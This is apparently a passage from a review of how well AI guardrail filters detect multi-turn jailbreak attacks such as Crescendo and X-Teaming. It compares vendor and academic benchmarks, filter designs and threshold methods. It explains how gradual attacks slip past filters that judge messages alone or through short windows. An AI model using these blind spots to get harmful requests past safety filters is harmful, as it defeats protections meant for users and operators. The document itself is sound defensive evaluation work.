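Judges can also apply different standards. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gives the answer the maximum score of 5. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also uses a five-point scale, scored by human labellers, but counts any answer at 3 or above as harmful, including partial compliance with major caveats. The same partly compliant answer could therefore count as a successful attack in the second study but not in the first. When the judge and the filter are the same model or closely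 related models, the judge will also tend to miss the harmful answers that the filter missed.

### Estimating accuracy without reading customers' messages

All these tests use conversations that the tester can read. A company would also like to know how well its guardrail works on real customers, but contracts and privacy rules may prevent anyone from reading their messages. *CorrectGuard*, by Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), proposes a way to estimate this without a person reading the messages. A separate evaluator, trained or prompted with labeled public examples, receives a customer's message and the guardrail's verdict, and estimates whether the verdict is right.

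If even a machine isn't allowed to read the text, the evaluator gets a fingerprint of the message instead. To make it, the system removes personal information, converts the message into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, keeps only each number's sign, and then adds random noise.

The researchers used 13 public datasets and always tested the evaluator on one it had not learned from, because real traffic also differs from the training examples. They used three open guardrails in place of commercial ones. The table compares how often each guardrail was right with how often an evaluator correctly judged its verdicts. An evaluator that trusted every verdict would match the first column.

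| Guardrail | Guardrail's own accuracy | Best evaluator that reads the text | Evaluator with fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 58% | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 78.9% | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 82.7% | 72.1% |

The evaluators that read the text used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and were clearly useful. But because a verdict is either yes or no, an evaluator that can detect when the guardrail is wrong can also give the right answer, so it is in effect a second, better filter. Fingerprints protected privacy more strongly but added little.

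Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the method to rank verdicts by how doubtful they are, rather than to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. Some of their evaluators give a probability that a verdict is right, but even the best of these was off by about 20 percentage points on average. The order of the scores was more reliable. Depending on the guardrail, the 24 to 36 percent of verdicts with the highest scores had an error rate of at most 10 percent. A company could send the rest to a stronger filter.

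The method is still unproven for gradual attacks. The datasets cover harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to extract information, but have no category for attacks that build up over a conversation. An evaluator that receives one message at a time would lack the same context that a per-message filter lacks, so it would probably mark many of the filter's misses as correct.

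## What tests of commercial filters have found

Only a few published tests have covered how a named filter handles multi-turn attacks. Two cover the large cloud providers' products, and both come from companies that sell competing filters. No university, government body or test laboratory appears to have published results for a commercial cloud filter on gradual attacks. Academic researchers have mostly tested open filters that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama Guard.

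### Highflame's comparison of ten filters

DeepContext, a February 2026 paper by Albrethsen and colleagues at Highflame, reports the fullest test. They ran ten filters on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. The attacks, the longest of which had 49 turns, came equally from six collections. People wrote two of the collections, programs generated three, and the paper labels the sixth "mixed". The harmless conversations came equally from four collections, which covered general chat, helpful-assistant dialogues, instruction following and function calling, in which a model operates other software.

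Three of the ten filters are commercial cloud products: Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Amazon's prompt-attack filter and Google's Model Armor. Highflame's own entry, DeepContext, stores its state as 2,048 numbers, which it updates as the conversation proceeds. It also uses the newest message directly in its verdict, so one blatant request can trigger the filter without any build-up.

The table lists the published results in order of F1, a score that combines recall and precision. The last column is calculated from the other figures and is not in the paper.

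| Filter | Recall | Precision | F1 | Mean turn of first flag | False-alarm rate, derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext (Highflame) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 4.24 | 3.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M (Meta) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 5.83 | 5.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 5.03 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 nano, instructed to act as a filter (OpenAI) | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 5.73 | 3.4% |
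| DeBERTa v3 Prompt Injection (Protect AI) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 5.27 | 9.8% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 4.56 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 3.12 | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 6.09 | 5.9% |
| Prompt-attack filter (AWS) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 5.61 | 18.7% |
| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 8.00 | 1.8% |

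The false-alarm rate for Model Armor takes four steps:

1. A recall of 0.54 on 210 attacks means that it caught about 113 (113.4 before rounding).
2. A precision of 0.63 means that those 113 made up 63 percent of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 180 conversations in all.
3. The other 67 or so (66.6 before rounding) were harmless.
4. Dividing 66.6 by the 800 harmless conversations gives 8.3 percent.

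The rate is recall × (210 ÷ 800) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. The published figures have only two decimals, which matters most for Amazon's filter. Its true rate could be from about 18 to 19.3 percent.

Microsoft's filter caught about 23 of the 210 attacks. The 95 percent interval for its recall is about 7 to 16 percent, so sampling chance can't explain a result this low. The intervals are roughly 34 to 47 percent for Amazon, 47 to 60 percent for Google and 77 to 87 percent for DeepContext. They account for chance in which attacks the researchers drew, but not for possible differences between these six collections and what a company's own users would send.

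The three cloud products failed in different ways. Microsoft's filter flagged only about 37 of the 1,010 conversations, counting both attacks and harmless ones. Amazon's flagged about 149 harmless conversations and only 84 attacks. Google's did best of the three, but in ordinary use its false alarms would still far outnumber the attacks it caught. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, about one in 155 of its flags would be correct, compared with about one in 44 for DeepContext.

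F1 is a poor summary of these results. A filter that flagged every conversation would be useless, but it would have perfect recall and 21 percent precision on this test, for an F1 of 0.34. That is well above Microsoft's 0.19 and close to Amazon's 0.38.

### Does the result show that memory was the problem?

Albrethsen and colleagues attribute Microsoft's low recall to missing context. They write that cloud systems "often evaluate prompts in isolation" and therefore miss nearly everything that builds up over a conversation.

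Lack of memory is probably not the main reason Microsoft's filter caught only 11 percent of the 210 attacks. In the paper's own table, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small detector with no memory of earlier turns, caught 60 percent with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Protect AI's DeBERTa detector, which is also small and keeps no memory, caught 61 percent. Model Armor, which Google says keeps no conversation history, caught 54 percent. Many of the attacks must therefore contain at least one passage that a filter can recognise without the rest of the conversation.

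A difference in purpose is a more likely explanation. Prompt Shields and Amazon's filter are designed to detect prompt attacks, so they can miss attacks that never try to override a rule. The paper does not list either company's harmful-content filters among the products tested. The two detectors also caught almost nothing in the paper's single-message test, where memory of earlier messages could not have helped.

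The 11 and 40 percent figures therefore each measure only one component. A customer who also turned on the harmful-content filters would catch at least as many attacks, and probably more, but would also get more false alarms. The paper does not specify which filters were on in Google's Model Armor, so Google's better result may partly reflect a broader set of checks.

### Weaknesses in the Highflame test

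Highflame sells a competing product, and it chose the attacks, the harmless conversations and the settings. It also trained DeepContext on examples from two of the six attack collections and one of the four harmless ones. Albrethsen and colleagues say they kept the specific test conversations out of training, but a filter can still learn patterns shared by conversations in the same collection.

The overlap in the attacks cannot explain DeepContext's whole lead. The two shared collections account for 70 of the 210 attacks. Even if DeepContext caught all 70, it must have caught about 104 of the other 140, a recall of 74 percent, to reach its published total. No other filter exceeded 61 percent on the full set. This calculation covers only the overlap that Highflame has disclosed, because the complete training set of 437,058 conversations is proprietary.

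A more serious problem is that the paper does not give the cloud products' sensitivity settings, which can change results a great deal. NeuralTrust, another guardrail vendor, tested Amazon's Bedrock filter on single prompts in July 2026. The filter caught 74.1 percent of jailbreaks when even low-confidence flags counted, and 44.8 percent when only high-confidence flags did. A similar difference in Highflame's test could reverse the order of Google and Amazon.

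The paper also does not state what text the cloud products received, which may have been only the newest user message, several recent messages or the whole conversation. In the main results, the larger open filters each received the last five turns. In the paper's sample transcripts, DeepContext scores the model's answers as well as the user's messages. If the cloud products received only user messages, they had less evidence than DeepContext, and the test partly measured how Highflame connected them.

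Amazon's 19 percent false-alarm rate may have a similar cause. NeuralTrust recorded a rate of 0.0 percent for Amazon's filter on 10,800 harmless single prompts. For 19 percent of typical four-turn conversations to trigger a false alarm, about 5 percent of messages would have to trigger one. The 200 function-calling conversations might explain the difference if they include developers' instructions to the model, which a prompt-attack filter can mistake for an attack. Highflame could check this by reporting false alarms separately for each collection, which the paper does not do.

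The scoring also favors filters that raise an alarm early. Every conversation in an attack collection counts as an attack, so the first flag counts as a success whatever caused it. In one sample transcript, DeepContext blocks a question that contains nothing forbidden, before the user has made the false claim on which the attack depends. The filter may have detected early signs of the attack, or it may have reacted to a style of conversation common in that collection. Readers can't tell which from the published figures.

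The paper also shows signs of hasty editing. It gives Granite Guardian's average delay as 125 milliseconds in one place and 1,430 in another. This discrepancy doesn't affect the recall figures, but it is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test before relying on their second decimal place.

### GuardionAI's leaderboard

GuardionAI's *Runtime Guardrail & LLM Security Benchmark* covers the same three cloud providers. GuardionAI calls its benchmarks "independent", but it sells ModernGuard, the guardrail that ranks first by a wide margin. The page is undated, but its companion ranking of models includes Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests the tests took place in 2025.

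GuardionAI is clearer than Highflame about settings. It set every product to medium or medium-high sensitivity and turned on only the filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks.

| Filter | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGuard (GuardionAI) | 84.6% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 16.3% |
| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | 27.9% | 93.5% | 43.0% | 2.4% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 10.7% | 76.4% | 18.7% | 4.7% |
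| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | 5.7% | 96.3% | 10.8% | 0.3% |

Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, Prompt Guard 2 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen guard model also appear on the leaderboard, but without scores.

The ranking uses F1, which favors ModernGuard. GuardionAI does not publish the number of attacks or harmless prompts, but its recall, precision and false-alarm rates imply about seven or eight harmless prompts for every ten attacks. With that mixture, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 above 70 percent, well above all three cloud products. ModernGuard scores higher than that, but it flags about one harmless prompt in six, which few companies would accept in a customer service product.

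GuardionAI's leaderboard is of limited use for judging how well filters catch gradual attacks, because it combines three kinds of attack into one score: single messages, Crescendo conversations, and TAP, an automated method that tries many variations and keeps the promising ones. If each kind made up a third of the attacks, Microsoft's filter, which scored 27.9 percent, could have caught anywhere from none to 84 percent of the Crescendo conversations. Amazon's could have caught at most 17 percent and Google's at most 32 percent. The real shares are unknown, so these limits are only illustrative.

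The leaderboard also ranks the three cloud products in the reverse of Highflame's order. Microsoft has the highest recall on the leaderboard and the lowest in Highflame's test, while Google's recall is 10.7 percent in one test and 54 percent in the other. A buyer who had read only one of the two could well be wrong about which product to avoid.

### LLM Guard and a single conversation

The third vendor test covers LLM Guard, an open-source filter from Protect AI. The results appear on the project page for Arc Sentry, a rival detector that Hannah Nine's company, Bendex Geometry, released in 2026. According to the page, Arc Sentry caught a Crescendo attack at turn two, while LLM Guard caught "0 of 8 turns".

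As far as the page shows, the eight turns belong to one conversation, so LLM Guard missed one attack. A filter that catches nine out of ten such attacks would still miss any given one 10 percent of the time, so this single miss can't be used to estimate recall.

The comparison is also uneven. Arc Sentry learns what a company's normal traffic looks like from about 20 sample prompts, then flags anything that produces unusual internal numbers in the model. In the project's main test, on 130 prompts, Arc Sentry had this preparation, while LLM Guard ran with its default configuration. According to the project's page, without suitable preparation Arc Sentry caught 90 percent of attacks in outside data but also flagged 93 percent of harmless prompts.

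### Tests of open filters and toolkits

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, a university study from April 2025, comes closest to an independent test of a widely used guardrail product. It tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit with encoded requests spread over several turns, and more than half got through. When the toolkit used OpenAI's GPT-4 to make its decisions, it stopped every attack but also flagged 96.1 percent of completely harmless multi-turn prompts.

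The GPT-4 version therefore barely distinguished attacks from anything else. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might well do better. The attacks were also layered, so the filter may have missed them because it failed to decode the text rather than because it lacked memory. Because NeMo's customers choose the model and write the instructions, the result applies to the particular versions that the researchers built.

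Llama Guard has received more attention than any commercial product. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tested Llama Guard and Google's open filter ShieldGemma on MHJ, the collection of human-written multi-turn attacks. Each filter received the whole conversation except the model's final answer. Llama Guard detected 35.2 percent of the attacks, and ShieldGemma detected 28.9 percent.

The 35.2 percent in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* is close to the 31.5 percent of human-written attacks that Llama Guard 3 caught without conversation history in the Conf-Guard study by Zhang and colleagues. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly coincidence. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* did not measure false alarms on harmless conversations outside its own data, so its figure could reflect a stricter or a more lenient filter setting.

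The same study gives a reason to be cautious about developers' figures. Its detector, MTAG-Probe, caught 78.6 percent of unsafe conversations in a test set from the researchers' own data, with a false-alarm rate of 5.5 percent. On MHJ it caught 16.8 percent, fewer than either of the established filters. The researchers had kept the test conversations from their own data out of training, as Highflame says it did with its test conversations, but the detector still did far worse on attacks from another source.

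Machine-written conversations can make an ordinary filter look nearly perfect. Mishra and colleagues ran the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 and a small Qwen3Guard on their own synthetic conversations. Both reached an AUROC of about 1.0, which means a randomly chosen attack almost always scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Even a small filter can apparently tell attacks from harmless conversations when a program has written both, but attacks that people write by hand seem to contain fewer obvious signs.

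Researchers also use the name "Llama Guard" for quite different setups. *Attention-Aware GNN-based Input Defense against Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2025) gives Llama Guard 3 only the user's messages. *TRACE* (2026) gives it the whole conversation and adds new instructions to consider where the user's requests are heading. According to *TRACE*, the original release scores individual messages, so a result from the adapted version would not describe how the filter performs when a company uses it as downloaded.

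The table lists the published tests of named filters, including two described earlier. "Interest" means anything the testers stood to gain if the filter did poorly.

| Test | Filters tested | Attacks and set-up | Attacks caught | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albrethsen and colleagues, February 2026 | Prompt Shields, AWS prompt-attack filter, Model Armor | 210 attacks, 800 harmless conversations; cloud settings and text sent not stated | 11%, 40%, 54% | Sell a rival filter |
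| GuardionAI, undated | Prompt Shields, Bedrock Guardrails, Model Armor | Single and multi-turn attacks combined; medium to medium-high sensitivity; no sample size | 28%, 6%, 11% | Sells a rival filter |
| Arc Sentry, 2026 | LLM Guard | One Crescendo conversation of eight turns | None | Offers a rival filter |
| *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, April 2025 | NeMo Guardrails | Encoded multi-turn attacks | Under half; all with GPT-4 | None apparent |
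| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Early Prompt Guard and Llama Guard | 600 ActorAttack queries, checked at the input | 0.5%, 3.3% | None apparent |
| Mishra and colleagues, July 2026 | Llama Guard 3 1B, Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Synthetic conversations, full transcript | Near-perfect separation; no recall at a fixed setting | Propose a rival method |
| *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, September 2026 | Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | MHJ attacks, without the final answer | 35%, 29% | Proposes a rival method |
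| Zhang and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama Guard 3 | No history; 5% of harmless conversations stopped | 32% of human-written attacks, 52–72% of machine-written ones | Propose a rival method |

Academic researchers also have a stake in the results, because a new method looks better beside a weak competitor. Their stake is smaller than a vendor's, and *Beyond Unsafe Detection* reported a result that made its own detector look bad.

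### What independent testers have covered

Independent researchers have tested commercial filters, but mostly not against attacks that build up over a conversation. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, compared 33 filters and general-purpose models from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*, including Lakera Guard. They measured recall, false alarms, delay and cost together, because a filter that does well on one measure can do too badly on another to be usable. Their jailbreak collection has 6,406 examples made with 13 techniques, none of which is gradual escalation.

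Waibl and colleagues' reason for excluding some kinds of attack helps explain the gap. They wanted examples that did not depend on any particular model, so they left out attacks that a program refines using a model's responses. That makes sense for single messages, since a filter should block a dangerous request whether or not it would have worked. A gradual attack is harder to separate from the model it targets, because each message follows from the model's last answer. A tester has to either replay recorded conversations, which has its own problems, or choose a model and accept that the results partly depend on it.

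*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) shows that researchers outside the vendors can get access to these products. It tested filters from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Lakera on safety in South-East Asian languages and cultures, not on gradual attacks. It also had to reconcile four scoring systems. Microsoft's filter returned whole numbers from 0 to 7, Google's from 0 to 3, Lakera's one of five confidence levels, and OpenAI's a continuous score. Any comparison of yes-or-no verdicts therefore depends on where the tester sets the threshold for each filter.

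The closest government work is GuardBench, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes it as 40 datasets for measuring how well filters flag harmful prompts and answers, in English and four other European languages. IBM mainly announced that its Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places, and it mentioned no result for gradual attacks.

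Vendors have published larger comparisons, but these also don't show how well filters catch attacks that build up over a conversation. NeuralTrust's July 2026 test used 21,600 single prompts. Some contained a request split into parts, but the filter received all the parts at once. Bedrock caught 62 percent of these split requests and Prompt Shields caught 18 percent. NeuralTrust acknowledges that building the test around its own categories gave it an advantage. Enkrypt AI's *When Guardrails Bend* reports 2,160 attack attempts on filters from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but its summary gives no separate figure for multi-turn attacks.

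Two commercial test laboratories plan tests that could fill part of the gap. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) describes a test of AI security products that includes "multi-turn and slow-burn extraction attempts". The laboratory plans to use each vendor's recommended default settings, run every case several times, and combine automated attacks with manual ones. SecureIQLab says nobody commissioned the methodology. The planned test is much closer to what a buyer needs than either vendor comparison.

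The plan has limits as a test for gradual attacks. Of its 32 scenarios, the closest is an attempt to reconstruct the developer's hidden instructions through systematic questions. Eight scenarios test for false alarms on inputs such as security training material, invoice numbers and long documents. None of the eight is a long, harmless conversation on a sensitive subject, where a filter that adds up risk over many turns would be most likely to raise a false alarm.

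The scoring also combines blocking with logging. A product gets 100 percent for blocking and logging an attack, 75 percent for only blocking it, and 25 percent for only logging it. A product that logged every attack but blocked none would score 25 percent, so a buyer couldn't read the final score as recall.

AMTSO is an industry body that sets standards for security tests. Its listing, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gives a start date of 4 April 2026 and a publication date of 20 July. SecureIQLab does not appear to have released product results by early December.

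The other laboratory, NSS Labs (2026), announced a guardrail testing programme in March, with the test equipment company Keysight as lead partner. NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* describes a method with eight areas (including resistance to prompt injection and the accuracy of policy enforcement) and hundreds of thousands of attack variations, but gives no results for any guardrail. Knowles (2026) reported in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the laboratory's white paper on such testing. All three sell products that a guardrail test might cover.

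## Whether reading the conversation improves detection

Real filters often use conversation history badly, although extra history cannot hurt an ideal filter. In published tests, several ready-made filters detected attacks no better with more history, and some did much worse. Detectors trained on whole conversations have done well, but mostly on recorded attacks that resemble their training data.

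### Three ways to use earlier messages

A filter that rereads the whole transcript stores nothing between turns. At each turn, the application joins all the messages so far into one text, and the filter gives a single verdict on it. The filter is usually a language model, which compares every token with every other token, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each. Reading them together requires about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the model, compared with about 1.6 million if each message is read separately.

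A sliding window limits how much text the filter reads at each check by keeping only the most recent turns. With a five-turn window, the filter reads turns five to nine when it checks turn nine. It read turn two earlier, but it never reads turns two and nine together, so if the harm lies in their combination, the filter never has all the evidence at once.

The third design keeps a running record. DeepContext, Highflame's detector, uses a gated recurrent unit, a small neural network that revises a list of numbers (the state) after each message. If *h* is the old state, the update works as follows:

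1. An encoder converts the new message into a list of numbers, *e*, with more weight on words that help to identify attacks.
2. A "reset gate", *r*, sets how much of the old state the network uses to interpret the message.
3. The network combines the two into a candidate state, *c* = tanh(*We* + *U*(*r* × *h*) + *b*). Training fixes *W*, *U* and *b*, and the tanh function keeps every number between −1 and 1.
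4. An "update gate", *z*, between 0 and 1, mixes the old state with the candidate. The new state is (1 − *z*) × *h* + *z* × *c*.
5. A classifier takes the new state together with *e* and estimates the probability of an attack.

Suppose one number in the state measures suspicion and is currently 0.20. A slightly odd message produces a candidate of 0.60 with *z* at 0.5, so the number rises to 0.40. The next message is small talk, with a candidate of 0 and *z* at 0.1, so the number falls only to 0.36. In a real network, a single number is unlikely to have such a clear meaning.

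The simple running total described earlier kept 80 percent of its previous value at every turn, whereas DeepContext learns how much to keep after each message. Step 4 only averages, but the candidate also depends on the old state. A mild message can therefore produce a higher candidate late in a suspicious conversation than at the start.

Albrethsen and colleagues print a sample Crescendo conversation in which DeepContext scored the first four user messages 0.11, 0.01, 0.15 and 0.86, and blocked the fourth. It had scored the model's answer just before that message 0.42.

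The state stays the same size however long the conversation gets, so the work per message does not grow. But the filter cannot go back to the original text if an early message that seemed irrelevant, and left no trace in the state, becomes important later.

### Giving the same filter more history

The most direct test changes only how much of the conversation a filter receives. Albrethsen and colleagues ran four language models as filters, once with the full transcript and once with the last five turns. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

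| Filter | F1, full transcript | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of the four did better with the full transcript, and Llama Guard 4 did clearly worse. The researchers suggest that as harmless text accumulates, the few suspicious passages have less influence on the verdict. That is plausible, but F1 alone isn't enough to tell whether the longer text caused more missed attacks or more false alarms. The comparison is also between the full transcript and a five-turn window, so it gives a reason to prefer the window but can't show whether five turns are better than one.

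In the Conf-Guard study, Zhang and colleagues ran the small 1B version of Llama Guard 3 with and without the earlier conversation. Each time, they set the threshold so that the filter stopped 5 percent of harmless conversations. The table shows the share of attacks the filter missed, first with an ordinary model behind it and then with a model instructed to comply.

| Attacks written by | Ordinary model, no history | Ordinary model, with history | Compliant model, no history | Compliant model, with history |
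|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40.7% | 37.2% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6% | 60.6% | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.1% | 42.8% | 28.4% | 59.1% |

Including the conversation history made the filter much worse on machine-written attacks and hardly changed its results on human-written ones. The differences in the first row were three conversations out of 86 and one out of 89. This is the cleanest evidence against the idea that adding history is enough to improve detection, because the filter, the attacks and the false-alarm rate were the same in each pair. But it comes from one very small filter, and a larger one might handle the extra text better.

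Hu and colleagues tested a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. It caught 36.2 percent of attacks when it read only the last four messages (about two turns), and 37.0 percent when it read the whole conversation and took a majority vote of three separate checks. The false-alarm rates were 3.4 and 3.2 percent, respectively. The instructions differed between the two versions, so this is a looser comparison, but reading the whole conversation evidently did not improve detection much.

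Microsoft's report that longer context weakened Crescendo points the other way, but without a figure it can't be weighed against these results.

### Recorded and adaptive attacks

Wang and colleagues tested whether filters that use the dialogue stop multi-turn attacks. They put each filter in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The table gives the attack success rates for the recorded ActorAttack queries and the adaptive X-Teaming attack.

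| Filter | What it checks | ActorAttack, recorded | X-Teaming, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.7% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | Input | 22.0% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | Dialogue | 22.3% | 96% |
| WildGuard | Input | 15.0% | 96% |
| WildGuard | Dialogue | 14.8% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner | Input | 14.3% | 92% |
| GuardReasoner | Dialogue | 10.7% | 95% |
| GradientCuff | Input, using the model's internal calculations | 11.8% | 64% |

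WildGuard and GuardReasoner both reduced the success rate of the recorded attacks, whether or not they checked the dialogue. Checking it noticeably improved only GuardReasoner's result, by 3.6 percentage points. Against the adaptive attacker, the three dialogue filters made no useful difference.

One reason is that the attacker could keep trying, so even a filter that stopped half of all attempts might barely change the final success rate. Only the GradientCuff filter clearly reduced X-Teaming's success, and it does not judge whole conversations. But it needs access to the model's internals, and it had the study's highest false-alarm rate on a set of everyday instructions, 8.3 percent.

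Two details weaken these results as evidence against conversation-level filters. First, Wang and colleagues describe the dialogue filters as relying on history, "both input and output", which could mean the whole conversation or just the latest question and answer. Second, the target model gave harmful answers to nearly all of X-Teaming's goals when no filter was used, so the attacker had only the filter to get past. A newer model that refuses more often would leave the attacker less room to experiment.

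### Detectors trained on whole conversations

The best published results come from detectors trained specifically on multi-turn attacks. Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler trained one on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. It reads up to 24 messages. An encoder first summarizes each message separately as a list of 768 numbers. A second network then compares the summaries to find patterns such as escalation, and it can also read individual words in any message.

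The researchers tested the detector on 5,856 attacks and 8,182 harmless conversations. They also removed parts of it to measure what each contributed.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Encoder with the summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Second network, summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Second network, words only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

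The version that averages the summaries is a useful baseline because averaging discards the order of the messages and the relationships between them. Comparing the messages added 15 points of recall, which is the strongest evidence that these relationships contain information a filter can use. Adding access to the individual words then cut the false-alarm rate nearly in half, perhaps because a harmless tutorial and a gradual attack can follow the same overall pattern but differ in their details.

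The test has an important weakness, because the detector may be recognising attacks that have already succeeded. The test labels a conversation an attack if any of the model's answers is harmful, and the detector reads everything except the last answer, so the text it reads can include earlier harmful answers. The detector also gives one verdict on each finished conversation, so the 92.1 percent doesn't measure whether it flags attacks in time.

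In July 2026, Mishra and colleagues tested ready-made filters on full transcripts, alongside their own detector, CRA-Net. CRA-Net tracks three signals over a conversation: how far the topic has moved, how much sensitive information the answers have disclosed, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. They trained it on synthetic conversations, then tested it on 750 human-written attacks and 222 harmless chats, each with three user messages.

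They report AUROC, the chance that an attack outscores a harmless conversation, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Filter | AUROC on human-written attacks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net, best version | 0.929 |
| CRA-Net, basic version | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.695 |

Qwen3Guard's result shows that a small filter can rank attacks almost perfectly when it reads the full transcript. But the researchers did not test it on the last message alone, so the result doesn't show that the history helped. Each conversation also had only three user messages, so the filter had little history to process.

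A filter also needs a threshold, so a good ranking is not enough. According to the same results, both Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 flagged every harmless conversation at the threshold meant to catch 90 percent of attacks. This is possible for Llama Guard 3 if its outputs are mostly yes or no, and are yes for fewer than 90 percent of attacks, because the only way to reach 90 percent is then to flag everything.

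The two figures for Qwen3Guard contradict each other. If a tenth of the attacks scored below every harmless conversation, its AUROC could not exceed 0.90. The threshold may have flagged all the attacks as well. Until someone resolves this, the AUROC of 0.997 is evidence that Qwen3Guard ranks attacks above harmless conversations well, but not that it has a usable threshold.

CRA-Net had a different problem with its threshold. The researchers had chosen it on synthetic conversations, and at that setting the basic version caught only 20.7 percent of the human-written attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.8 percent.

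### What Conf-Guard guarantees

Conf-Guard addresses how to choose this threshold. After each answer, it takes a safety score from an existing filter, where a low score is suspicious. If the score is at or below the threshold, Conf-Guard ends the conversation before the user can read that answer. The company chooses a target, such as stopping 90 percent of attacks in time, and collects attack conversations in which someone has marked the first harmful answer.

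Each of these attacks has a lowest threshold that would have stopped it in time. Suppose the company has 60 attacks. Conf-Guard sorts their 60 lowest thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 55th. If a new attack comes from the same source, its lowest threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 61 places in the order. The chance that the 55th threshold is high enough to stop it is therefore at least 55/61, or 90.2 percent.

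With *n* attacks and a target *γ*, the method uses the value at position (*n* + 1) × *γ*, rounded up. For a 90 percent target, that position does not exist when there are fewer than nine attacks, so the method can guarantee the target only by ending every conversation at the start.

The proof by Zhang and colleagues requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it does require the following:

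- The new attack and the collected ones must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Hiring randomly chosen testers from one pool would satisfy this, but an attacker with a new technique would not.
- The company must choose the filter without using the collected attacks.
- The marked turns must be correct. In a hand check of a tenth of the attacks in three of the datasets, people agreed with the machine's labels 95.5 percent of the time.

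The guarantee applies to a single conversation, and an attacker can keep starting new ones. The 90 percent is also an average over the sets of attacks a company might collect, so a threshold based on one particular set could do worse.

The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues allowed Conf-Guard to stop 5 percent of harmless conversations, the highest target any version could support was about 97 percent for attacks written by GPT-4.1 and 55 percent for those written by people, both with the compliant model. A company that wanted a 90 percent guarantee against the human attacks would have to interrupt many more ordinary users.

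Conf-Guard's good results are little evidence of whether reading the conversation helps, because most of the filters it used read only the latest message or exchange. The extra score it added is also based only on the latest text, and measures how far a message or answer is from the five most similar ones in a harmless collection. For several filters, this distance alone, without the filter's own score, worked best for catching GPT-4.1's attacks. Those attacks apparently contain text unusual enough to identify without the earlier messages.

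### Why the results conflict

Results for Qwen3Guard varied widely. It separated attacks from non-attacks almost perfectly in Mishra and colleagues' test, but a larger version caught only 36 percent of attacks in Highflame's test and 44 percent of the human-written attacks in the Conf-Guard study. Part of the difference is that Mishra and colleagues reported AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, while the other two reported recall, which does. The attacks also came from different collections.

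A detector can do much better on a dataset it was trained on. The human-written attacks that Qwen3Guard ranked so well come from CoSafe, a public dataset. Highflame used CoSafe to train DeepContext, and other developers may have trained on it too.

CRA-Net did not reliably detect types of attack missing from its training data. Mishra and colleagues trained it on two types of attack and tested it on a third. Its AUROC was 1.000 when the third type was behavioral conditioning, 0.447 when it was fragmentation and 0.000 when it was aggregation leakage, where it rated every harmless conversation as more suspicious than every attack. Training and testing the basic version on reworded copies of the synthetic conversations lowered its overall AUROC from 0.993 to 0.829.

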